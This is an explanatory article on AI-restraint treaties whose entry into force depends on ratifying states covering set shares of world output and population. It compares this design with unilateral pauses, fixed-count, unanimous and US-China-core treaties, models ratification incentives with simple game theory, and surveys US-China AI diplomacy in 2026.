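# AI treaties that take effect only when their parties cover a set share of world output and population

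## What a coverage threshold is and why it is discussed for AI

A coverage threshold is a clause that delays a treaty's legal effect until the states that have ratified it together account for a stated share of some quantity. Climate agreements have used shares of greenhouse-gas emissions, and shipping conventions have used shares of merchant tonnage. Economists call this device a minimum participation clause. A double threshold sets two shares, and the ratifying states must reach both. For artificial intelligence, the two under discussion are a share of world economic output and a share of world population. The treaty would restrain the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. States could ratify it early because it would not bind any of them until enough others had ratified.

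The case for the output test starts from competition. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful systems, holds that nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for long while others carry on. If states with three quarters of the world economy stop on the same day, most of the rivals that each of them worries about have stopped too. (Output is a crude stand-in for the ability to build frontier AI. A small rich state with the right chips may matter more than a large one without them.)

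The population test addresses a different complaint, that a few wealthy governments would be writing rules for everybody. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system that excludes large parts of the world will struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy, since those who must comply with the rules should have some part in shaping them.

### From signature to entry into force

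Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signing shows support for the text but does not yet oblige the state to carry it out. That obligation requires ratification, the formal act by which a state that has signed consents to be bound. Domestic law determines who must approve ratification. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have consented. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.

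The state then sends a document recording its ratification to the depositary, a state or body that receives ratifications and announces when the conditions for entry into force have been met. A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. Those states are then parties, and all others are non-parties.

A treaty's drafters are almost entirely free to set the conditions for its entry into force. Under the general rules in Article 24 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text specifies or the negotiating states agree. If the text doesn't specify this and the states haven't agreed on it, every negotiating state must consent before the treaty binds anyone, so any one of them can block it. A state that consents after the treaty is in force becomes a party on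 the date of its consent, unless the text provides otherwise. Provisions on ratification, entry into force and the depositary's functions apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text, so they can operate before the treaty itself is in force.

The convention itself shows how long the gap between signature and entry into force can be. It opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Its text required 35 ratifications or accessions (an accession has the same effect as ratification for a state that did not sign), followed by a thirty-day wait. For more than ten years, it had signatures but no parties. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it.

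Thirty-five is a count of states. Gazette.ie's *First countries sign up to binding AI treaty* reported that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires only five ratifications, including three from the Council's members. A coverage threshold replaces or supplements the count with a measure of how much of the world the ratifying states make up.

### The specimen clause

A concrete clause makes the mechanism easier to follow. The one below is an illustration, and no government or institute has proposed it:

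> This treaty enters into force when the states that have ratified it account for at least 75% of world output and at least 65% of world population.

Let *y* and *p* be a state's shares of world output and world population, and let *R* be the set of states that have ratified. The treaty enters into force on the first day that the sums over *R* satisfy Σ*y* ≥ 0.75 and Σ*p* ≥ 0.65. A usable clause would also have to specify which statistics, from which year, the depositary uses for the shares, and would probably add a waiting period.

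The table shows a hypothetical order of ratification. The shares are approximate whole percentages, close to recent International Monetary Fund figures for output at market exchange rates and United Nations figures for population.

| States that ratify | Output added | Output total | Population added | Population total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 27 members of the European Union | 18 | 18 | 5 | 5 | Not in force |
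| Japan, United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea | 10 | 28 | 3 | 8 | Not in force |
| India | 4 | 32 | 18 | 26 | Not in force |
| Brazil, Indonesia | 3 | 35 | 6 | 32 | Not in force |
| United States | 26 | 61 | 4 | 36 | Not in force |
| China | 17 | 78 | 17 | 53 | Output test passed |
| Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh | 1 | 79 | 8 | 61 | Output test passed |
| Ethiopia, Mexico, Philippines | 2 | 81 | 5 | 66 | Both passed, in force |

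The European states ratify first and wait through seven further rounds, during which the treaty's limits on AI do not bind them. The limits do not bind the United States on the day it ratifies either. China's ratification carries the total past 75% of world output, which would be enough for the treaty to take effect if output were the only test. The specimen clause also tests population, and the ratifying states hold only 53% of the world's people at that point, so another six populous countries must ratify. When the last of them does, the treaty binds all 42 ratifying states at once, from Germany to Ethiopia. The remaining 150 or so states are non-parties and can join later, one at a time.

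If the states ratified in a different order, the date would change, and so would the state whose ratification completes the tests. The number of states needed could also change. If a very small state such as Malta came last, the treaty would already be in force without it. Whatever the order, no state would have to restrain itself under the treaty until the ratifying states had passed both tests.

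### Two meanings of "conditional"

People who work on AI governance also use the word "conditional" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with a coverage threshold. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, promotes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" whose condition concerns danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and then sets out the treaty's design.

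Under the treaty, public AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set an amount of compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems) above which regulation applies. A developer training a model above that amount must submit to audits at intervals during development, some of them by public examiners who can inspect the model's inner workings. It must also show that its security and risk management are adequate. Development can continue unless the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk from loss of human control, other malfunction or malicious use. If they do, the states that are parties must make sure that development pauses.

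A coverage threshold determines whether the treaty binds at all. It depends on who has joined, and the depositary checks it using a list of ratifications and a table of statistics. The Observatory's condition concerns a particular model, and the institutes would check it repeatedly while the treaty is in force to decide whether one developer has to stop.

A treaty can require both that its parties meet a coverage threshold and that evaluators find a model dangerous before anyone has a duty to pause. If the ratifying states have met the threshold and the institutes find nothing alarming, training continues under audit. The worrying case is when evaluators find a model unacceptably dangerous but the ratifying states account for only 60% of output, below the threshold, because the treaty then obliges nobody to do anything.

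The two conditions also differ in how reliably they can be verified. Population and output figures are published, though some are disputed. Evaluations of AI models are much less certain. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive, that small changes to the prompts can shift results considerably, and that the British institute itself has ruled out treating its tests as certificates of safety.

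"Threshold" also has two meanings. In most writing on AI treaties, it means the amount of training compute, measured in operations, above which rules apply to a model. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. This kind of threshold determines which models a treaty covers and has no bearing on when the treaty starts.

### Published AI proposals

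No published AI treaty proposal is known to make entry into force depend on the parties' share of world output, world population or both. Such a proposal may have been missed, because entry clauses sit near the end of a draft and commentators tend to pass over them. For example, the review by Scholefield and colleagues has headings for risk thresholds, regulation, types of agreement, verification and incentives, but none for entry into force.

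Full treaty drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes treaty text meant to postpone AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft treaty under which states would ban the development of human-level AI and lower the treaty's compute thresholds as algorithms improve.

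When authors discuss who has to take part, they mostly name countries. Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty would need the United States and China as parties to be effective, and report that PauseAI gives priority to those two, followed by the European Union. This is a judgement about effectiveness, but a drafter could turn it into an entry-into-force clause by listing the states that must ratify the treaty. A threshold based on share of world output addresses some of the same concern without naming countries.

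The proposal closest to the double threshold comes from Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for a new treaty-making process for AI. His *Harnessing AI* describes an assembly of states that would write the rules, with votes weighted primarily by population and GDP. In *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, he justifies this weighting by citing the vast disparity in power between states, in AI and more broadly, and the three billion people who are illiterate or lack internet access. He presents the weighting as a starting arrangement.

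Guerreschi has picked the same two quantities, then, and for recognisably similar reasons, but he applies them to a different decision. Weighted votes settle what the text will contain. For the moment at which the text binds, *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* falls back on a count: the assembly's charter would take effect once 65% of the participating states had ratified it. His model is the United States Constitution, which required ratification by nine of the thirteen states. The specimen clause happens to contain the figure 65% as well, but there it refers to people. Sixty-five per cent of participating states could be a sliver of the world's population or most of it, depending on who turned up. (Guerreschi thinks as few as seven states could begin the process.)

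### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China together produce about 43% of world output, according to the table, so a clause like the specimen depends heavily on both. Their governments are talking about AI but have not announced negotiations on a treaty to limit its development.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, their governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the U.S. text uses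 "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese text uses "AI". The two commitments are to exchange views and to pass on warnings, and neither limits how fast or how far a company may train a model.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

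Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain and gave no timetable. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead.

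This is weak evidence of a willingness to slow down. VOA reported that Trump declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that the technology has some bad elements and needs watching. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has dissented, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

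Xi has been more favourable towards joint action in public. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that he urged the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. But this does not commit him to slowing AI development. Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg reported, and a cap on frontier training would probably reduce what it can offer them. American limits on chip sales give Beijing another reason for suspicion, since a freeze agreed now could lock in any lead the United States has.

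The founding treaty of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China had proposed a year earlier, dates from July 2026. As a treaty, it has its own conditions for taking effect. A second multilateral text, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", followed in September. It is not a treaty and creates no legal duties, regardless of who endorses it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The trade truce between their countries runs until 10 January 2027.

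## How AI treaties with simpler conditions fail

Governments can restrain AI without setting thresholds for shares of world output and population. A single government can order its own developers to stop. A treaty can take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, only when every state has consented, or as soon as a few leading powers have joined. Campaigners and researchers have published texts close to most of these designs, and each design would be easier to draft than a double threshold.

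### One state stops first

Suppose the United States ordered its companies to stop training models more capable than today's best, and no other country did the same. Chinese companies would keep training. After some months their best model would match the best American one, and later models would surpass it. The US government could then let its companies resume, having given up its lead for only a delay, or keep the ban in place while somebody else built the technology it had judged too dangerous.

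Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next closest country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

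Such estimates rest on simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead of its best-placed rival and would reach some dangerous capability in *T* months. If the leader stops for good and the rival keeps to its old pace, the rival gets there in *T* + *g* months. The pause has delayed the danger by *g* months, whatever the value of *T*. The delay therefore depends on the lead over the best-placed developer that stays out, and adding more states to a pause gains no time unless doing so brings in that developer.

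The six-month figure is a rough estimate from late 2025, and it assumes that the rival keeps to its old pace. The rival may instead slow down when it has no leader to copy, or speed up if engineers and investors move to it. Cutting off its supply of chips would have a limited effect because training methods keep improving. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the number of computing operations needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a rival with a fixed stock of chips could, after a year, train a model that would previously have taken three times as many chips.

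The same reasoning keeps individual companies in the race. Elon Musk has indicated that he participates partly because he believes the race would happen without him.

PauseAI's proposal nevertheless calls on individual countries to pause right now, and singles out the United States, or California specifically, because virtually all the leading AI companies are there. This is consistent with its doubts about long pauses by one country if the pause is short and meant to start negotiations. A leading country that gives up a few months of its advantage shows that it is serious, and a rival that suspected a trick has less reason to refuse talks.

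There is some history on the side of this argument. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature less than three years later. But Washington already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it was giving up much less than the leader in AI would be. (The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years.)

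The other argument for going first is that any delay is useful because safety researchers can work during it. How much six months would help depends on how hard one thinks the remaining problems are. The MIRI researchers think even a five-year halt might not be enough. Someone more optimistic about safety research could reasonably value six months more highly, provided the leader spent the time on that research.

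A leader that wanted more than this would have to make its restraint depend on its rival's. It might announce a six-month stop and promise to extend it only if China stopped as well. That is an early form of conditional agreement, although the leader has to stop first.

### A fixed number of ratifications

The only AI treaty with a simpler condition that governments have adopted and signed is the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 30 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires five ratifications, including three from member states, followed by a waiting period. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, so a fifth ratification on 10 January would bring it into force on 1 May.

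The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May, at a ministerial meeting that the Council of Europe (2026) convened in Chișinău. The United States signed on the day the convention opened for signature but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

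Even a requirement of five ratifications can take years to meet. The European Union counts towards the five but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because it is not a member. None of the Union's 27 member states has signed in its own name, so the three will probably have to come from the 19 Council members outside the Union, 15 of which have signed.

The fifth ratification, when it comes, need not involve any state with a leading AI developer. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could together supply the ratifications still needed. All four belong to the Council, and their combined population is under 600,000. None has an AI industry to restrain, except possibly a few start-ups.

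Raising the required number of ratifications wouldn't solve this unless nearly every country had to ratify. The United Nations has 193 members, so a treaty that required 191 ratifications or fewer could take effect without either the United States or China. Requiring 192 would guarantee at least one of them, and only requiring all 193 would guarantee both.

This hardly matters for the Council of Europe's convention, because its purpose is different. It commits each party to keep the use of AI, primarily by its own public authorities, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If Iceland keeps its police from misusing facial recognition, people in Iceland benefit whether or not China does the same. For private companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly, as Norway has declared it will, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine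 has declared it will.

The convention also leaves out most of what a treaty on frontier AI would have to cover. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a company could train the most capable model in the world with little change to its plans.

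One party loses little when others stay out, so there is a good case for starting early with whoever is ready. The convention's membership rules strengthen that case. The drafting group consisted of the 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Those states may sign at any time. Under Article 31, the Council's ministers can invite others only after the convention has entered into force, and only with the parties' unanimous consent. China was not in the drafting group, so it would need an invitation. If the five ratifications came from the European Union and the four small states above, Andorra alone could keep China out. This rule is defensible for a human rights convention whose preamble refers to states that "share the same values",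 but it would be perverse in a treaty meant to restrain the leading developers.

One draft treaty that would impose real restraint needs only two ratifications. Miotti's 2023 text for a global compute cap would ban the development and use of AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and would have states regulate those above 10²¹. Under Article XIII, the treaty is open to all states and enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, whichever states ratify. The United States and China could therefore bring it into force on their own, but so could two states as small as Monaco and Tuvalu.

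If two small states with no frontier developers joined Miotti's treaty, they would lose nothing, and the world's large data centres would run as before. A leading state would risk more by joining, because once the treaty is in force, it binds each new party on the thirtieth day after that party deposits its ratification, whether or not its rivals have ratified. If the United States ratified next, American companies would have to stop the work the treaty prohibits a month later, while Chinese companies could continue. The United States would be in the same position as a state that had stopped alone, except that it would also have to give six months' notice before leaving.

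Requiring a set number of ratifications protects only the states that ratify before that number is reached, and the states that most need the protection are likely to ratify last. Rival governments that foresee this will each wait for the other to ratify first.

One argument for Miotti's low number is that the treaty would do more than impose a cap. The parties would also set up a hotline for AI emergencies, protect whistleblowers, hold a review conference in Geneva every year and negotiate the founding of an international agency. Two willing governments could usefully begin all of this without waiting for a reluctant majority, and show that some of it works. But a few states can't usefully ban training by themselves, and the draft puts the ban under the same entry condition as the other measures.

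### Consent by everyone

PauseAI calls for a treaty that "needs to be signed by all UN member states", in a version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024 and still displayed in May 2026. The proposal has no clause on entry into force and does not mention ratification, so the sentence is probably best read as a statement of how many states should eventually take part. If it were a condition for entry into force, any one of the 193 governments could stop the treaty from taking effect.

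Suppose a treaty takes effect only if all 193 states ratify it, and each state has a 99% chance of ratifying within five years, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. If each state's chance is 95%, which would still be extraordinary support, the chance that all of them ratify is about one in 20,000. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and heavy pressure on the last few to ratify would raise these odds. The calculation also leaves out bargaining, which would lower them.

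A government may refuse to ratify in order to win something unrelated to AI, such as relief from sanctions, the cancellation of a debt or recognition of a border. It knows that its ratification is as necessary as any other, and that the states worried about AI would concede a good deal to get it. A state that holds back for this reason is called a holdout. If the others make concessions to the first holdout, they encourage the remaining states to hold back as well. Meanwhile, the treaty binds nobody, and the leading developers continue training AI models.

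States may delay ratification without acting in bad faith. A parliament may dissolve before the vote, a coup may leave two governments claiming the same seat at the United Nations, or a small foreign ministry may have forty other treaties to process. Even when a treaty needs ratification from only a short list of states, refusals can keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

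The MIRI researchers make a serious case for universality. They argue that a halt must cover every country to be effective, because one superintelligent system built anywhere would endanger everybody. They point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has lived with those exceptions, but if the researchers are right about superintelligence, it could not safely allow even one exception to a halt.

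The fact that some states must eventually join the treaty does not mean the others should wait for the last of them before it takes effect. The non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970, and its inspections ran while membership grew to nearly universal over the following decades. Some absences are also less dangerous than others. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of the 193 states have far fewer. If one of these states refuses to join, it becomes a problem when chips and engineers start to move there, and the parties would have some chance of noticing that.

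A condition requiring consent from every member of the United Nations would also leave out Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's AI chips but is not a member. The MIRI researchers suggest that Taiwan could join in AI controls much as it does in nuclear inspection. It is outside the non-proliferation treaty but has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a condition that refers only to members of the United Nations would not require Taiwan to do the same for AI.

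### A core of leading states

Naming the states that must join is the obvious way to prevent a country as small as Andorra from bringing a treaty into force, or one as small as Tuvalu from blocking it. In practice, those states would be the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place. The MIRI draft, which has precise provisions on membership, comes closest to this design.

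The draft calls its parties collectively the coalition. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, governs the coalition. The Council acts by consensus, so either country can block any decision. Each can also veto decisions of the coalition's technical body, which sets the detailed limits on training and research. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them. Other parties may submit recommendations, but the Council need not adopt them.

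The privileges also cover day-to-day supervision. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model in Paris would need signatures from both countries' inspectors.

The draft is much less complete on entry into force. The MIRI researchers write in their commentary that no agreement would be viable unless both countries were party to it, but the article on membership does not make this a legal condition. None of the fifteen articles is devoted to signature, ratification or entry into force, and the closing articles, on revision, withdrawal and duration, set no requirement either. Yet other provisions depend on the date the agreement enters into force. The first review conference takes place three years after that date, and models trained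 before it face a stricter limit on further training, 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁴.

If governments signed a text with this gap in it, and had not settled the matter some other way, the default rule of the Vienna Convention would apply and every negotiating state would have to consent. The effect would then depend on who had been in the room. With only American and Chinese negotiators, the agreement would start when both had ratified, which is presumably what its authors intend. With forty governments at the table, there would be forty vetoes, and the treaty would have acquired a unanimity rule that nobody had chosen. (The draft is an example for discussion, and its authors leave much of the detail to annexes. The gap would be easy to fill.)

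An appendix describes how governments might build up to the full agreement in six stages. The researchers present it as a hypothetical path and do not recommend it over others:

1. The two heads of state issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start to track chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports once a year on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before major training runs. Other countries may begin to disclose their data centres voluntarily.
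3. They lead negotiations on the limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with its ban on large training runs.
5. Governments use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They apply the solutions and proceed.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. The appendix gives no dates and no criteria for when one stage has ended and the next must begin. Neither country has to stop anything until the fourth stage. They could therefore remain at the second stage indefinitely, notifying each other of ever larger training runs.

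A treaty that depends on a core of two states fails most simply if one of them refuses to join. No other state can take its place, and its government knows this. The two governments also have more to bargain over than any others, including trade and Taiwan, and a dispute over any of these issues could delay ratification. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

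Suppose that both do ratify. The treaty would take effect without needing any of the other 191 members of the United Nations, and they could have no vote on its amendments. Only some of them will join. The researchers estimate that if nobody enforced the halt outside the two countries, the next closest developer would catch up with the halted frontier in a couple of years. The list of two would then be out of date, because a third state would be leading and the entry condition would never have required its consent.

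The researchers expect this second failure to be avoidable. They argue that a coalition that includes both powers could attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones, through its influence, offers of security and control over access to AI infrastructure, backed by sanctions and stronger measures against non-parties. Keeping the core small would also make it easier to update the limits as AI rapidly changes, because fewer governments would have to agree.

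The argument that other states would join is more convincing for small economies, which sanctions would hurt badly, than for a large state that could withstand them and hoped to lead in AI.

| Design | What triggers it | Who can block it | Who can be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state stops first | A decision by its own government | That government alone | Every other state, including the closest rival |
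| A fixed number of ratifications | The ratification that completes the number | No single state, if enough others are willing | Any particular state, including both the United States and China |
| Consent by every UN member | The 193rd ratification | Any member | Places outside the United Nations, such as Taiwan |
| A core of the United States and China | Ratification by both | Either of the two | The other 191 UN members |

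## How a threshold changes each state's decision

A treaty that takes effect after two ratifications can bind a state before its rivals have stopped, while one that waits for every state gives each of them a veto. A coverage threshold is a middle option. Economists have studied such clauses since the early 1990s, mostly for climate agreements, and a simplified version of their models shows how a threshold changes a government's decision.

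Suppose there are *N* identical states, and each must decide whether to join a treaty restraining frontier AI. A state that joins gives up profits and capabilities worth *c*. Its restraint makes the world somewhat safer, which is worth *b* to every state, including itself. If *s* states are parties, each party gets *sb* − *c* and each outsider gets *sb*. Without a treaty, every state gets zero. The examples below use ten states, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.5. Because the states are identical, any eight of them hold 80% of both output and population, so counting the parties is enough to check both parts of a double threshold.

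A state that stopped alone would get 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If all ten stopped, each would get 7.5, so every state prefers a treaty covering all ten to no treaty. But each would do better still, getting 9, if the other nine stopped and it carried on. A state that does this is a free rider, because it gains from the others' restraint without accepting any itself.

### Three parties without a threshold

In the first case, the treaty binds whoever joins, and the parties continue it only while they gain from it. Three parties get 0.5 each. If one left, the other two would get −0.5 each and end the treaty, and the state that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. A fourth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 3 by staying out, because the three will continue without it. The treaty settles at three parties, and the ten states together get 22.5 out of a possible 75.

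This reasoning comes from the study of price-fixing cartels, whose members are also tempted to leave the restraint to others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies it to treaties, which no third party can enforce. In both of the paper's models, when many countries share the resource, an agreement achieves little more than they would without cooperating.

The number three in the example is *c*/*b* rounded up, the size of the smallest group whose members gain from restraint. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) uses the same simple payoffs. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) uses an earlier model in which each state chooses how much to do, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The stable number of parties in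 that model is also three, whether there are ten states or two hundred.

Real treaties often do better than this. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, noted that the standard model helps explain why cooperation is difficult but can't account for environmental agreements with very wide membership. He listed several changes to the model that might account for them, including a minimum participation clause.

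### A threshold of eight

Now suppose the treaty binds nobody until eight states ratify it. If exactly eight ratify, each party gets 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, and each of the two outsiders gets 8.

Suppose one of the eight states is deciding whether to pull out before the treaty starts. Without the clause, the other seven would carry on, and the state would get 7 outside the treaty instead of 5.5 inside. With the clause, its departure would leave only seven ratifications, so the treaty would not start and the state would get zero. The clause changes what happens when a state refuses restraint, but not what the state gives up by accepting it. With a threshold of ten, a state would get 7.5 by staying in and zero by pulling out.

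This works only if the other seven would really do nothing, but they have a reason to go ahead as a group of seven, which would get them 4.5 each. They could sign a new treaty with a lower threshold, and a state that expected them to do so would refuse to join the first one. The third assessment report of the IPCC, the intergovernmental panel that reviews climate research, concluded that the threat to do nothing would not be credible in the vast majority of cases. It also pointed out that the number of parties usually ends up above the minimum, in which case no single state's absence would have stopped the treaty.

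However, seven governments that wanted a new threshold would have to negotiate it and take the text back through their parliaments. This could take years, and the state that refused would go without the benefits in the meantime. The strength of the threat also depends on how badly the seven would do without the eighth, and in the climate example they do quite well.

### Adding competition

A state that limits its AI developers may fall behind states that don't. We can represent this as an additional harm *d* to each party for every state outside the treaty. A party's payoff is then *sb* − *c* − *d*(*N* − *s*), which simplifies to 2*s* − 12.5 when *d* = 1 and the other values are as before.

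| Parties | Each party, no competition | Each party, *d* = 1 | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −10.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −6.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | none |

Joining now leaves a state better off than having no treaty only if there are at least seven parties. A treaty that took effect after three ratifications would leave each party 6.5 worse off than before.

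The general minimum comes from requiring that a party's payoff be at least zero:

*sb* − *c* − *d*(*N* − *s*) ≥ 0

*s*(*b* + *d*) ≥ *c* + *dN*

*s* ≥ (*c* + *dN*) / (*b* + *d*)

The smallest worthwhile number of parties is the right-hand side rounded up. Here the right-hand side is 12.5/2 = 6.25, so the minimum is seven. If *d* is zero, the formula gives *c*/*b*, which is three parties, as in the first example. The minimum rises with *d*, and with ten states and these costs and benefits, it reaches all ten once *d* exceeds 6.5. The minimum never exceeds *N* as long as a treaty covering every state is worth having.

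When there are many states, *c* matters little and the minimum share is close to *d*/(*b* + *d*). If one more outsider hurts a party as much as one more party helps it, just over half the states must join. If the outsider hurts three times as much, the share is about three quarters, which is the output figure in the specimen clause. (Nobody has measured *b* or *d* for AI, so the match proves nothing about the right level.)

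Competition also partly solves the credibility problem. If the threshold is seven and one of the seven states refuses to ratify, the other six would get −0.5 each by going ahead, so their threat to do nothing is believable. At a threshold of eight, the threat is weaker, because if one state refuses, the other seven could still go ahead and get 1.5 each. Setting the threshold at the smallest number of states that makes going ahead worthwhile therefore puts the most pressure on each state to ratify, but it leaves the most states outside.

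### Why ratifying early costs little

A government deciding whether to ratify doesn't know how many others will. With a threshold of eight and *d* = 1, its payoff depends on that number as follows.

| Others that eventually ratify | If it ratifies | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

If too few others ratify, the treaty never takes effect and the government loses nothing by ratifying. If exactly seven others ratify, its own ratification brings the treaty into force and it gets 3.5. Ratifying never leaves it worse off than having no treaty. Without a threshold, the first state to join would get −10.5 until others followed.

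Ratifying before the threshold is met still has small drawbacks. A government uses up parliamentary time and quarrels with its AI companies over a treaty that may never take effect. It also gives up some control over timing, because the start date depends on when other states ratify. That may be years later, when a different government holds office and the technology has changed.

The last two rows show why a government might stay out. If eight others will ratify anyway, joining them leaves it 2.5 worse off. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz 2006) sets out the resulting calculation for governments that are unsure of one another. Each government multiplies the gain from completing the quota by the chance that its own ratification will do so. It weighs this against the loss from joining needlessly, multiplied by the chance that the others will meet the quota without it.

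If a government thinks each of the other nine will ratify independently with the same probability, the figures in the table imply that it does better to ratify when that probability is below about 81% and to wait for the others when it is above. At about 81%, each government is indifferent between the two. If all ten ratify with that probability, at least eight will do so about 72% of the time. A treaty that would benefit everyone therefore has more than one chance in four of failing, even if no government is hostile to it.

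With a threshold of ten, no state gains by staying out. A state's decision matters only if the other nine ratify, in which case it gets 7.5 by joining and zero by refusing.

### What the clause leaves unsolved

The first row of the table also implies that a government has no reason to ratify if it expects nobody else to, because ratifying alone would achieve nothing. Ten governments can all expect the others to stay out, and all be right. McEvoy and colleagues acknowledge that this outcome is an equilibrium of their model, meaning that no player can gain by changing its choice alone. They exclude it because they consider only equilibria in which a player who changed course would be strictly worse off, and a state that ratified alone would be no worse or better off. In practice, a modest domestic drawback to ratifying is therefore enough to keep everybody out, and a modest reward for leadership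 is enough to bring the first states in. Ratifying in public helps, because the remaining states can see with each new ratification that theirs is closer to making the difference.

Once eight states have ratified, the clause gives the last two no reason to join. Each free rider gets 8, while each party gets 3.5, so every state would like to be one of the two even before the treaty takes effect. When seven have ratified, each of the other three would rather ratify than see the treaty fail, but would much rather one of the others did it. All three may therefore wait a long time for another to ratify.

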